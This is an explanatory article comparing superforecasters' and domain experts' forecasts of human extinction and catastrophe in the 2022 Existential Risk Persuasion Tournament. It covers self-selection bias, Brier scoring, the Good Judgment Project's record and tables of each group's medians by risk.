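# Generalist superforecasters as a comparison group for domain experts on extinction risk

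## Why ask people outside the field about extinction?

Most published estimates of the probability of human extinction come from people who study the dangers for a living. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods, asked both these specialists and people known only for forecasting well. They took part in an online contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October. The median specialist gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median forecaster gave 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (July 2023). The two groups argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

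The domain experts had research or professional experience in the risk in question, such as AI, nuclear weapons or pathogens. The superforecasters had shown top accuracy in a forecasting tournament; the name originally referred to about the best 2% of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme. Superforecasters are normally generalists, who answer questions on many subjects and have no career in the one being forecast. In the XPT, extinction meant either the death of every human or a fall in world population to below 5,000. The organisers asked separately about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast for catastrophe was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters.

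The forecast gap is the difference between the two groups' medians, expressed as a ratio or in percentage points. For extinction, the higher median is six times the lower, a difference of five points. For catastrophe, it is a little over twice the lower, a difference of eleven points. The ratio matters most to anyone who multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, because the result changes in the same proportion.

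The experts may give the higher number because they know more, or because people who thought extinction unlikely never became experts in it. The medians would look the same in either case, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

### Why nobody can score the answer

Forecasting researchers usually settle this kind of dispute by waiting for the outcomes and scoring the forecasts. They check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% happen about 10% of the time. Researchers also compute a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) across questions. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores 0.04 on that question, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

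Neither Brier scores nor calibration can show whether the superforecasters' 1% forecast of extinction by 2100 or the experts' 6% forecast is better. If humanity survives to 2100, the 1% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.0001 and the 6% forecast 0.0036. Lower scores are better, so the 1% forecast would beat the 6% forecast, and a forecast of zero would beat both, whatever the risk really was. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Calibration can only be measured over many comparable cases. In a hundred centuries like this one, we would expect about one extinction if the superforecasters are right and about six if the experts are, but we can observe only one century.

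History is a poor guide to the risk of human extinction. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, and it depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. The base rate for human extinction is zero, as it would be for anyone alive to calculate it. A base rate drawn from the extinctions of other species, or from past pandemics, varies with the cases chosen, and that choice is open to dispute.

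Forecasts of catastrophe could be scored, since there would be survivors, but only once and after a long wait. Ezra Karger, an economist and a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, explained the wider difficulty to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. If forecasters are asked about a batch of events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, very likely none will occur, which makes it very hard to learn who judged the odds well. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. A reader who must choose between 1% and 6% therefore has to consider who the forecasters were and how they came to take part.

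### How estimates can rise without new evidence

Self-selection bias arises when people's prior beliefs influence whether they join the group whose beliefs a survey measures. The worry applies most to the risk community, the people and organisations whose main concern is existential or global catastrophic risk. Its estimates could drift upwards in three ways without anyone learning anything about the risk.

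The plainest reason is that beliefs about extinction affect who enters the field. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction this century has a strong reason to change career, which someone who read the same books and settled on 0.01% lacks. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar argument about the timing of AI rather than its danger. It treats a person's view of when human-level AI will arrive as partly a matter of knowledge and partly a matter of loosely independent traits such as general optimism. Optimists about progress are more likely to enter the field, so the experts as a group will probably expect human-level AI too soon, by decades in AI Impacts' estimate.

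A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* made a similar complaint about surveys of researchers at AI companies, comparing these researchers to philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but it would be a mistake to infer that most philosophers are. But a philosopher of religion could answer that specialists believe because they know the arguments best, and the survey figures alone aren't enough to rule that out.

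A researcher who works through the arguments and decides that the risk is negligible also has little reason to stay in the field, and surveys of the field miss those who leave. The written record can be skewed in a similar way, because people often don't write about things they don't expect to happen. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it, so a reader who tallies the predictions finds only early ones. Extinction forecasts are probably more exposed to this bias than most, because few people would write a book to say that humanity will very likely be fine.

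People who stay in the field also reinforce one another's views. Before the XPT, a widely cited source of estimates was a table in *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that many people refer to these forecasts although they are one person's, and he recalled arguments in the tournament in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book. If ten colleagues take an estimate from one source, or from each other, a survey counts roughly one independent opinion as ten. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the strongest proponents of AI risk in the tournament overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. We would expect this if they mostly hear from like-minded people, but also if they simply assume that others think as they do.

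### A worked example

An invented population gives a sense of how much entry alone can do. Its members are all equally well informed about extinction. They still disagree, because they differ in temperament and in the weight they give to speculative arguments. Their estimates follow a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the estimates form a bell curve. The median is 1% and the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten, so about two-thirds of people fall between 0.1% and 10%. (The curve puts some 2% of people above 100%. Treat them as certain of extinction; the medians below stay the same.)

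Suppose that only people with an estimate above 3% enter the field. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48, so 3% is 0.48 standard deviations above the population's median of 1%, and about 32% of a bell curve lies above that point. Half of those people, or 16% of the population, have higher estimates than the median entrant. This places the median entrant one standard deviation above the population's median, at 10%. The median in a survey of the field would therefore be about ten times the population's, even though people in the field have no extra knowledge.

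The assumed spread is wide but plausible. Hanania, a political commentator, discusses a 2022 chart in which experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 100%, spread roughly evenly on a log scale. An even spread over three orders of magnitude has a standard deviation of about 0.9 orders of magnitude. If the population's spread were only half an order of magnitude, the same 3% threshold would give a median of about 5% among people inside the field.

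The sharp cutoff is harder to defend, since that chart includes experts who put the risk at 0.1%. But a mild preference has much of the same effect. If each tenfold rise in a person's estimate only doubles the chance that the person enters the field, the median estimate in the field is about 5%, close to the figure for the XPT's experts, and about one member in twenty still puts the risk below 0.1%.

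The arithmetic doesn't show what the true risk is. The population's 1% estimate could be much too low, in which case selection would have moved the field closer to the right answer by accident. Members of a field could also start at 1% and raise their estimate to 6% after seeing good evidence.

### What outsiders remove, and on what assumption

If the problem is how people enter the field, one remedy is to ask the same question of people who earned their standing another way. Superforecasters earn theirs through accuracy on short-run questions, many of them about geopolitics, whatever their views on extinction. In principle, then, their level of concern about extinction doesn't affect whether they join or stay in the group, and they don't spend their careers among people who share one opinion of the risk. If they study the same material as the experts and still put the risk at 1%, the experts'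 extra five percentage points need an explanation.

Outsiders also help with a related inflation of risk estimates, which comes from how researchers choose causes and would arise even without any selection of people. When researchers rank many possible threats using noisy estimates and concentrate on the top of the list, they end up focusing disproportionately on threats they overrated by chance. The blogger titotal (2026) applies this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, to existential risk in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, but warns that the post is not a rigorous scientific article. Someone who took no part in the ranking does not inherit the error if they make their own estimate instead of copying the researchers'.

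Another remedy is to survey AI researchers more broadly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and tests for bias in who took part. The sample extends well beyond the risk community, but it includes only people who chose to work on AI, and AI Impacts suspected that this choice skews opinion.

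Recruiting outsiders needs an assumption of its own: nothing related to the answer may have selected them either. If short-run accuracy rewards people who expect the world to go on much as before, or if the superforecasters who agree to take part differ from those who decline, the 1% carries a bias too. Even the worked example contains a small version of this. Once everyone above 3% has gone into the field, the median among those left outside is 0.4%, not 1%. (The distortion almost vanishes if the field takes only a tiny fraction of the worried people.)

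Selection could also have lowered the experts' figure. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend some 50 hours forecasting them, though he thought this a minor concern because the experts' answers resembled those in earlier surveys. The raw difference of five points combines these effects with whatever the experts know that the superforecasters do not.

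### Tetlock's programme and the 2022 proposal

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, did much to establish the practice of testing specialists against generalists. His early research found that experts were overconfident and that expertise improved forecasts less than experts would have thought. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* he says that subject specialists know less than they think on some categories of question and struggle to beat simple extrapolation on others, but he rejects the conclusion that they are useless. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded four large geopolitical forecasting tournaments and supported five university teams, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. The superforecasters came out of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which took part in the tournaments.

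In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) asked how to apply forecasting tournaments to a subject where feedback on accuracy comes slowly or never. The delay may itself make forecasts less accurate. In Tetlock's earliest tournaments, accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", thinkers who reason from one big theory, when they made five-year forecasts within their own speciality. He attributed this to a lack of accountability, since people who will not learn the result for years feel freer to follow their theory. With a forecast for 2100, most forecasters' careers will end before the result is known.

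Karger and colleagues' main method is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts, which gives a result in days. Because the reward depends on opinions rather than events, the rules have to prevent collusion and lazy guessing, so that each team does best by working out the most reasonable answer and expecting the other team to do the same. Karger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such predictions were often as accurate as direct forecasts of the events. They also acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. For example, if self-selection has caused a field's median to drift to 10%, two teams from that field will each correctly predict 10% for the other and score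 perfectly.

The paper builds several exercises on this device. In one, teams draw up conditional trees, which link a distant outcome to nearer events that would raise or lower its probability. Another is the hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament, where a team earns credit when its explanations move other people's forecasts in the right direction. The XPT used a version of this. Karger and colleagues would also replace the Brier score with a logarithmic one, under which a forecaster's score can never recover if they call something impossible and it happens. They oppose any rule that penalises under-estimates of extinction risk more than over-estimates, because it would mix advocacy into the forecasts. They predict that people who see the threat as imminent will favour such a rule.

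They want generalists and specialists in the same tournament, but they argue for this because of the groups' skills and diversity of viewpoint, not as a cure for self-selection. They expected superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists. They suspected that specialists would be better at naming warning signs, but would raise more false alarms about events that fitted their theories and be slower to notice when things went another way. They gave even odds that mixed teams would beat teams of either kind. Their confidence in the superforecasters rested on past work, nearly all of it about questions that resolve within a year or two.

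## How are superforecasters identified, and what does their record cover?

Most of that past work comes from the IARPA tournaments of 2011 to 2015. The agency wanted better ways to collect and combine probability estimates from a large crowd. It asked its five university teams the kind of geopolitical and economic questions that US intelligence agencies ask their own analysts. One of the five was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock launched with Barbara Mellers, a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions over the four years. IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, and the project spent two more years competing against control groups and intelligence analysts.

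### Volunteers, questions and scores

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project initially recruited 2,246 volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Each needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. They were mostly American (76%) and male (83%), with an average age of 36, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. Those who answered at least 25 questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy, which was rewarded only with a place on a leader board. The ordinary forecasters whom superforecasters went on to beat were therefore well-educated hobbyists, not specialists or typical members of the public.

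In those two years 199 questions closed. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102. Volunteers chose which questions to forecast and could revise a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed.

The project scored them with the original form of the Brier score, which adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no" and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question, this is twice the score from the simpler version explained in the previous section. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.5. The project averaged each person's score over days as well as questions, which rewards people who are right early and react quickly to news.

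### Earning the title

At the end of the first year, Mellers and Tetlock's team put the five best performers from each of its twelve experimental groups, 60 people in all, into five elite teams of twelve. The researchers called these people superforecasters and described them as the top 2%, though 60 out of 2,246 is nearer 3%. In the following years, the top 2% at the end of each year received the title (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Nobody had to show knowledge of a particular subject. The first superforecasters qualified on one season's scores, relative to the other volunteers.

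Superforecasters came from fields including law, pharmacy, biochemistry, photography, computer science, venture capital and mathematics. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call them "super-generalists" in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, because the tournaments covered too many topics for anyone to master them all.

Superforecasters also worked much harder than members of regular teams. In the second year they answered an average of 95 questions, compared with 61 for regular team members, and made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6. Mellers and her colleagues later found that how often people updated their beliefs was the best single behavioural predictor of their accuracy. The title of superforecaster therefore partly reflects a willingness to follow news on topics such as Syria or the eurozone for months for little pay.

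Mellers and colleagues (2014) found no sign that the first year's winners slipped back towards the average in the second, as would be expected if they had simply been lucky. A follow-up, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015), found that the elite groups had held their accuracy for two years running. Individuals were less steady. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a review for AI Impacts, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept the title from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

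A correlation that high is hard to attribute to luck. But the group's steady average is weaker evidence of skill, because the winners joined elite teams just as any scores inflated by luck would have been expected to fall. Better teammates could have raised their scores enough to offset that fall. All 60 were put into elite teams, so there was no comparison group of similar top performers working in ordinary conditions. Mellers and colleagues describe superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

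### How large the advantage was, and where it came from

The project also randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates when they had them, and watch for overconfidence and other common errors. The scores below come from the second year and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month; lower scores are better.

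| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, superforecasters scored about 0.19, roughly half the 0.39 of untrained people working alone (lower is better). Training lowered the score of people working alone to 0.36, and trained teams scored 0.28. Together, 45 minutes of training and teamwork therefore closed a little over half the gap between ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. The remaining 0.09 reflects talent, effort and working with other top performers, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

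Diligent updating can't account for all of the superforecasters' lead over everyone else. In the table, they were already well ahead in the first week, with 0.25 against 0.38 for the best of the other groups. Their lead does grow in relative terms as a question nears its end, when fresh news matters most.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts. The more accurate forecasters had greater cognitive ability, knew more about politics, gave fairer consideration to evidence against their own views and spent longer deliberating. No single trait determined accuracy. Intelligence had a correlation of only 0.23 with accuracy, in a group already well above average in intelligence. A statistical model that combined traits, working conditions and habits had a multiple correlation of 0.64 and predicted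 accuracy about as well as the previous year's score did.

Part of the project's success also came from how it combined individual forecasts into the ones it submitted. Its best formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then usually pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, on the reasoning that several people who each hold part of the evidence should be surer together than any of them is alone. For example, if the combined forecast is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. The exponent of two is only for illustration, as the project estimated its own from data. Mellers and colleagues report that this method beat a simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%.

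Some of the best-known figures for the project describe these combined forecasts, including its 60% and 78% leads over IARPA's official control group in the first two years. They are weak evidence about the XPT's 1% figure for extinction, which is a plain median of individual superforecasters' forecasts. Applying the exponent to that median would be a poor choice anyway, since squaring the odds turns 1% into about 0.01%.

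### What the questions had in common

The tournament questions covered wars, elections, treaties, markets and occasionally epidemics. Most asked about events between a month and a year away. According to Kokotajlo, the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. This suits a contest, because questions with obvious answers don't separate good forecasters from bad ones, but it leaves little evidence about how well anyone judges events that are very unlikely from the start.

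Forecasters did give very low probabilities, particularly when a question was about to close. If a president is secure and only a week remains, 1% is a sensible forecast that he will lose office. Such a low probability is justified mostly because so little time is left, which is not true of a forecast that runs to 2100.

The scores also reveal little about skill at forecasting very low probabilities. If an event's true probability is 1%, a forecast of 6% has an expected score only 0.005 worse than a forecast of 1% on the tournament's scale. Superforecasters led trained teams by 0.09, so a person could confuse 1% with 6% on every such question and still easily qualify as a superforecaster. The project's calibration check was similarly coarse. Mellers and colleagues sorted forecasts into bins about five points wide, so forecasts of 0%, 1% and 2% on a yes/no question all fell into the same bin.

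Results were mixed where researchers could check forecasts at the extremes. Calibration was generally very good. Superforecasters had the best calibration of any group, though they were still somewhat overconfident. Calibration was worst for forecasts of 100%. When volunteers called an outcome certain, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life and about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update. These figures pool the volunteers and do not separate out the superforecasters, who updated far more.

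There is better evidence that superforecasters can make fine distinctions in general. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to seven equal categories and scored them again. Rounding worsened the superforecasters' average score by 10.4%, compared with 3.3% for trained teams and 0.5% for untrained individuals, so the detail in the superforecasters' numbers was informative. However, each category was about 14 percentage points wide, so 1% and 6% both fall in the lowest one, and the result doesn't show whether superforecasters can reliably tell them apart.

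A question from the first year shows how a surprise can hurt the scores of people who reason from base rates. On 1 September 2011, forecasters were asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. Such clashes had happened in roughly a fifth of four-month periods. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates slightly as weeks passed without incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned those scores. The trained teams may still have been right to say 15%, since events with that probability should happen about one time in seven. Mellers had the many similar questions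 needed to check.

Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look, but Kokotajlo cites a finding that, over the four years of tournaments, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead. He adds that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty, so the tournaments can't directly show how well the same methods work on advanced AI. He still thinks the methods are worth copying, because they look like general habits of good reasoning and because people who did well on some questions tended to do well on others.

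### Did they beat intelligence analysts?

Superforecasters owe much of their reputation to the claim that they beat professional analysts who could read classified information. Campbell first heard of the Good Judgment Project through a radio report that its forecasts were "often better" than those of such analysts, and later joined its fourth season (*What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project*, 2015). The margin is usually given as 30%, a figure that comes from Seth Goldstein and colleagues' comparison of the project's forecasts with those from the US intelligence community's internal prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability.

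Accounts of this result differ on who outperformed the analysts. In 2017, Mellers and colleagues wrote that superforecasters outperformed analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%. In 2019, Mellers and colleagues credited "intelligent lay people" who had the benefit of all the project's methods, from selection and training to the formula that combined the forecasts. Kokotajlo quotes a statement from the project that the Good Judgment Project as a whole beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30%, and that superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market, open to ordinary volunteers, by about the same margin.

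If the project's best forecasts beat both markets by a similar amount, then the volunteers' market and the analysts' market must have been about equally accurate. It is still remarkable that amateurs with newspapers roughly matched professionals with secret reports, and it suggests that the reports added little. But it also suggests that the 30% advantage came largely from picking out the top performers and combining their forecasts well, which nobody did for the analysts. If the top 2% of analysts had also been put in elite teams, the analysts might have closed much of the gap.

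A market of professional analysts also differs from a panel of specialists on the country in question. In 2022, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the comparisons between top forecasters and domain experts and found only thin evidence that the forecasters do better. The tournaments give good reason to trust superforecasters over other volunteers on questions of this kind, but they don't show that a superforecaster would forecast better than a virologist on a question about viruses.

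### Does good judgment carry over?

Comparing superforecasters with domain experts on extinction risk makes sense only if the superforecasters' skill extends beyond the questions on which they showed it. Mellers and colleagues tested one version of this idea in the 2017 study. They gave two online surveys, six months apart, to superforecasters, regular forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates with no forecasting experience. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates; the second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively.

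Some tasks had no right answer but could reveal sloppy thinking. Participants read statements about current events, such as one saying it was "likely" that China would seize a disputed shoal by the end of 2014. They gave the probability that best matched the wording, along with the lowest and highest it could reasonably mean. Superforecasters generally gave narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "almost impossible" was 15 points wide, compared with 26 for regular forecasters and 33 for undergraduates. They also distinguished more sharply between "almost impossible" and "almost certain". But they were no better than the others at interpreting a phrase consistently across events.

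Other tasks tested probabilistic reasoning. In one, 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Participants had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The answer is about 8%, because false positives far outnumber true ones. Forty percent of superforecasters came within a percentage point of the answer, compared with 18% of regular forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. On the easiest of the five such problems, about an HIV test, the figures were 78%, 49% and 44%.

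Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task. When Mellers and colleagues combined the measures into a single score, it correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Good judgment on one kind of task seems to go with good judgment on others. Still, 60% of the superforecasters got the cancer problem wrong, which depends on a 1% base rate, and on most of the problems, those who answered incorrectly were about as far off as anyone else.

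Some of the superforecasters' lead may also come from practice, because they had spent at least a season in elite teams, while the regular forecasters had received no training in probability and had worked alone. Every reasoning problem contained all the information needed to solve it, whereas a question about human extinction doesn't supply the numbers, and much of the argument is over which ones to use.

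Evidence on forecasts over decades is much scarcer, because it requires forecasts that were recorded decades ago. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and his colleagues scored forecasts he had recorded in 1988 and 1997, with horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose two subjects that change slowly and rarely, nuclear proliferation and national borders. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but had no advantage on borders. The generalists were not superforecasters, as the forecasts were made more than a decade before that title existed. Even so, the result on proliferation is evidence against a simple preference for generalists, and proliferation is much closer to extinction risk than an Italian confidence vote is. Two subjects are too few to show whether specialists would have an advantage in forecasts about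 AI or engineered pathogens.

### How an extinction question differs

The XPT took people who had earned their title on the tournament questions and asked them about something unlike those questions in several ways:

- In 2022 the year 2100 was 78 years away, about 280 times as long as the average tournament question stayed open.
- Tournament forecasters saw their scores as questions closed and could learn from them, which they can't do with a forecast for 2100.
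- The organisers of the IARPA tournaments looked for questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, whereas the dispute over extinction is between 1% and 6%.
- A forecaster can look up how often deadly clashes at sea happen, but human extinction has no past cases to count.
- Superforecasters gained some of their advantage by updating their forecasts often as news came in, and this week's news says little about the end of the century.
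- A careful newspaper reader can follow a leadership crisis. The danger from an engineered pathogen depends on technical details that take far longer to learn.

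## What did the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find?

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT to make up for some of these differences. Participants had months to work on their forecasts, could consult people who knew the technical details, and could earn rewards long before 2100. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. The other 15 studied general long-run risks to humanity.

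### How the tournament worked

The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., the commercial successor to Tetlock's project. According to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, some had earned the title in the original research and others by doing best in the company's later short-run tournaments. The institute found its experts by advertising and approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. As a result, many of the experts belonged to the existential risk community.

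The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own and wrote down their reasons. They later joined teams to compare forecasts, but superforecasters and experts argued directly only after months of work. Each team kept a shared document with the strongest case for its median forecast, the reasons for plausible lower and higher figures, and the main points of disagreement. Participants held their discussions in comment threads. One participant, replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, remembered the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

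The tournament had 59 questions, on subjects ranging from malaria deaths to the number of nuclear warheads. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, writes in an account quoted on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten that the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions assigned to them and encouraged them to look at more.

The organisers could score forecasts for dates up to 2030 against what happened. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted the answers of both experts and superforecasters, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. Participants' own figures for 2100 did not affect their scores, so the 1% and 6% for extinction are stated opinions with no reward for accuracy.

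The organisers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the team discussions because they worried that teams explaining how a disease could kill everyone might come up with dangerous ideas. They asked these questions in surveys before and after the tournament instead, and asked for numbers without reasons. All 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey (Williams counts two more biorisk experts than the tournament's report does), but only 73 superforecasters and 7 biorisk experts completed the second.

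### The medians

The table gives each group's median at the end of the tournament, or in the closing survey for pathogens. For each individual risk, the experts' median comes only from specialists in that risk (about 30 people for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and 7 for pathogens). The expert group therefore changes from row to row, while the superforecaster group stays nearly the same. The last two columns give the gap between the two medians as a ratio (experts' divided by superforecasters') and in percentage points.

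| Event, by 2100 unless stated | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
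| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.48 |
| Engineered pathogen, catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Engineered pathogen, extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 0.99 |
| Natural pathogen, catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Natural pathogen, extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 | 0.008 |

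Both groups gave very low estimates of the risk from natural disasters other than disease, such as asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions. The superforecasters' medians were 0.05% for catastrophe and 0.0043% for extinction. Wash Park Prophet's *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blogger's summary of the results, gives the experts' median for catastrophe as 0.09%. That figure is less reliable than those in the table, because the same post gives the experts' total for catastrophe as 28.95%, whereas the institute reports 20%.

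Participants forecast the totals separately and did not have to make them match their forecasts for individual risks. The superforecasters' median extinction forecasts for the individual risks add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% total. Medians of different questions don't have to add up, and the total also covers causes that had no question of their own. Even so, the mismatch is a reason not to put much weight on the second digit of any of these figures.

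The gap between superforecasters' and domain experts' estimates of total extinction risk probably isn't due to chance in who took part. A commenter on the institute's announcement looked at the 95% confidence intervals and found that the upper end was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about three times for domain experts, while the two groups' medians differ by a factor of six. These intervals describe where the median of similar people would lie, as another commenter pointed out, and don't measure how unsure each forecaster was.

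The forecasts behind the medians also varied widely. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that 5 of 157 participants gave a probability of exactly zero for extinction by 2100, as did 7 of 163 for extinction through AI and 10 of 161 for extinction through nuclear weapons. Changing those zeros to 0.0001% would barely affect a median, but a single zero makes a geometric mean, a common way to average small probabilities, equal to zero.

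### Percentage points and ratios give different pictures

In percentage points, the gap between superforecasters and domain experts was largest for AI. Their probability estimates differed by 9.9 points for an AI catastrophe and 4 points for a nuclear one. For extinction, they differed by 2.6 points for AI and about half a point for nuclear weapons. The institute's announcement accordingly describes the groups as disagreeing most about AI and least about nuclear war.

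In relative terms, experts and superforecasters disagreed about as much on extinction from AI as on extinction from nuclear weapons. The experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear weapons, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 13 nuclear experts. Both experts and superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons.

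The ratio between the two groups' forecasts matters when assessing a single risk, but comparing risks by expected deaths requires the difference in percentage points. With a world population of eight billion, the 2.6-point gap on AI extinction amounts to about 210 million expected deaths, and the gap of roughly half a point on nuclear extinction amounts to about 38 million.

Dividing a group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how likely it thinks a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. (The quotient of two medians isn't the median of everyone's quotients.) For AI, the results are fairly close, at 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, so most of their disagreement about AI extinction is over whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

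With nuclear weapons, more of the disagreement is over severity. The same division gives about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* also suggests that the groups differed more over nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than over the chance of conflict. Forecasters who doubted that a nuclear war could end humanity pointed out that it would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. The groups' median probabilities that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030 were close, at 4% for superforecasters and 4.5% for nuclear experts, though only four nuclear experts answered.

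### The hundredfold gap on engineered pathogens

The largest gap by ratio for 2100 is on extinction through an engineered pathogen, where the experts' median was 1% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. This gap is among the least reliable figures in the table because the experts' median comes from only seven people. The gap was closer to tenfold when the tournament began. Williams reports that the superforecasters' median fell by an order of magnitude between the two surveys, while the experts' rose slightly. Half the biorisk experts had dropped out by the second survey, so the small rise may only reflect who stayed.

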